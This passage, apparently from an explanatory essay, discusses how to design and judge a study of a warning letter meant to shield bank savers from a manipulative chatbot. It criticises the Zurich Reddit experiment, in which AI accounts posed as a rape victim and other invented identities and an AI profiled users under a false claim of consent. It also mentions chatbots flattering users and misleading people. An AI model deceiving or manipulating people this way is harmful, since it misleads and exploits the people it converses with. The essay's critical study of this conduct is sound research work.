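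Researchers took 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls, on subjects such as taxes, climate policy and how chatbots should behave. They had 4,088 Americans talk to one of six language models, without instructing the models to persuade anyone. Three-quarters of the participants discussed the proposals and the rest discussed travel. Proposals that had gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain support among people who discussed the proposals with an AI. The researchers found no such pattern among those who discussed travel.

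The resemblance was only partial. Deliberation had brought Democrats and Republicans 0.31 points closer together on a scale from 0 to 10, but the researchers found no sign that the chatbots did. Opinions became slightly more spread out after the AI conversations, but less spread out in the polls. One possible reason is that chatbots tell users what they want to hear more often than political opponents do, though the researchers did not test this.

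In a study of political advice, researchers could count movement towards the result of a deliberative poll as good influence and movement away from it as bad. The advice would succeed if it reduced movement away from the result without affecting movement towards it. But the benchmark describes average opinions, so it can't show what any one person ought to think. A chatbot could also move people towards the result by lying, so people who don't know which advice each participant received should read a sample of the conversations and look for deception and pressure.

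Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Somebody has to choose the briefing material for a deliberative poll, and the approach comes from Western liberal democracy. Polls also go out of date, which is why the researchers left out immigration. A chatbot may sometimes inform people better than the poll did, and the benchmark would then wrongly penalise it.

### What simulated savers can and can't do

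*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) gives good reason not to rely on language models to play the savers, although they would be much cheaper than real people. The simulated changes of opinion resembled real people's only when the researchers gave the models people's actual starting opinions, and even then only for some models. The paper also suggests that a simulation becomes less accurate as its opinions move away from that starting point. A persistent persuader works over many rounds, so errors could build up over the weeks the study is meant to examine.

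Other researchers are checking simulations against people. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compares models' reactions to arguments with those reported by real readers, but only after a single message. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) describes a simulated listener for longer conversations and uses a language model to judge how human the transcripts look. A simulated saver could pass that test and still give in more easily or later than a real person would. Unlike a real saver, it also has no money at risk and no brother from whom it might hide its use of the chatbot.

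Simulated savers are more useful for finding faults before real people take part. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) describes a tool that generates 50 fictional participants and checks their reasoning for different interpretations of a question. The bank could use a similar tool to find confusing sentences in its letter.

Researchers could also test the chatbot's instructions in advance, but these tests can mislead too. Velez and colleagues replayed the opening messages of real conversations to make their chatbot argue for and against basic income about equally often. In the final test, it raised the subject in 30 percent of conversations when arguing for the policy and 23 percent when arguing against it. The gap was wider when people used the chatbot.

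### Deceiving people fairly

The study can't work if savers know from the start which chatbot is manipulative. Researchers at the University of Zurich faced a similar problem and told people nothing. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others.

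The researchers also had an AI guess users' age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their old posts. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes an instruction that falsely told this AI the users had given informed consent. Jaidka and Ahmed's *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments and found that two-thirds referred to the other person's identity or claimed an identity for the AI.

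The Zurich researchers argued that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible and that the study's importance justified breaking the forum's ban on AI comments. They said they had checked every comment for harm. The university's ethics committee had called the project "exceptionally challenging" and advised them to inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* reports that, according to the university, the lead researcher had left before the experiment began. After the forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, the researchers apologised and decided not to publish.

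The researchers' strongest argument, that people behave differently when they expect manipulation, doesn't justify using people who never agreed to join a study. The study also harmed the forum as a whole, which was built on honest debate, because its members now had reason to wonder who was real. Scientists gained little from it. The released comments don't show which version of the AI wrote them, so nobody can use them to work out which approach persuaded people.

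Velez and colleagues showed that a study can use a covert chatbot and still obtain informed consent. They told participants at the outset that they might encounter persuasive information, without saying what it would be about. This disclosure acts as a mild warning to everyone, so in the savings study it could make the letter look less useful than it would be to people who suspect nothing. That bias is worth accepting so that people can decide whether to take part.

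The consent form should also say that the researchers will withhold some details until the end, that people can stop at any time, and that they can lose only money the study has given them. The chatbot shouldn't invent a personal history or mention real funds. The researchers could also forbid it from making general claims such as "fees hardly matter", which savers might apply to their own money before they learn the truth. That rule would make the chatbot less persuasive than a dishonest company's.

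At the end, the researchers should explain what the chatbot was trying to do and pay everyone what the better funds would have earned. Corrections can work well. Costello and colleagues corrected people by telling them that an AI had misled them and by having another AI rebut its false claims. In their first experiment, belief in the conspiracy theory fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. But those people were corrected immediately, while participants in the savings study would have to wait until after the three-month follow-up, which is another reason to limit the deception to fictional funds.

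### Deciding in advance what counts as success

Before recruiting anyone, the researchers should publish their rules for excluding participants and their analysis code, and say which results would count against the letter. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the journal flagged a well-known paper because some criteria in the manuscript differed from those in the published analysis. The paper's researchers had reported the problem themselves, and they say that a reanalysis gives results of similar size. Publishing the code before collecting data would make such a mismatch easier to catch.

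Suppose 8,000 people finish in the four main groups and about half follow their chatbot. The letter's effect with one chatbot would then have an uncertainty range of about 3 percentage points either way, and the net benefit a range of about 4. The researchers could commit to these verdicts:

| Verdict | Result |
|---|---|
| Success | The whole range for the net benefit is above zero, and the range for the loss with the honest chatbot stays below 5 points |
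| Mixed | The whole range for the net benefit is above zero, but the loss with the honest chatbot could be 5 points or more |
| Failure | The range for the net benefit includes zero and stays below 10 points |
| Backfire | The whole range for the net benefit is below zero, or the letter clearly leads more people to follow the manipulative chatbot |
| Undecided | Anything else |

The 5- and 10-point limits are judgements, and the bank should set its own before it sees any data. By these rules, the letter that protected 20 savers but made 8 others miss out on good advice would get a mixed verdict. The bank might still send it to customers who are likely to meet dishonest sellers, but not to everyone.

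A letter could also improve people's choices while making them overconfident or secretive. The researchers should test for each harm in the earlier table and report any they find, even if the letter also improves choices. But if they ran six separate tests, each with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, a harmless letter would have roughly a one-in-four chance of failing at least one. They should therefore require stronger evidence on each test than they would for a single test.
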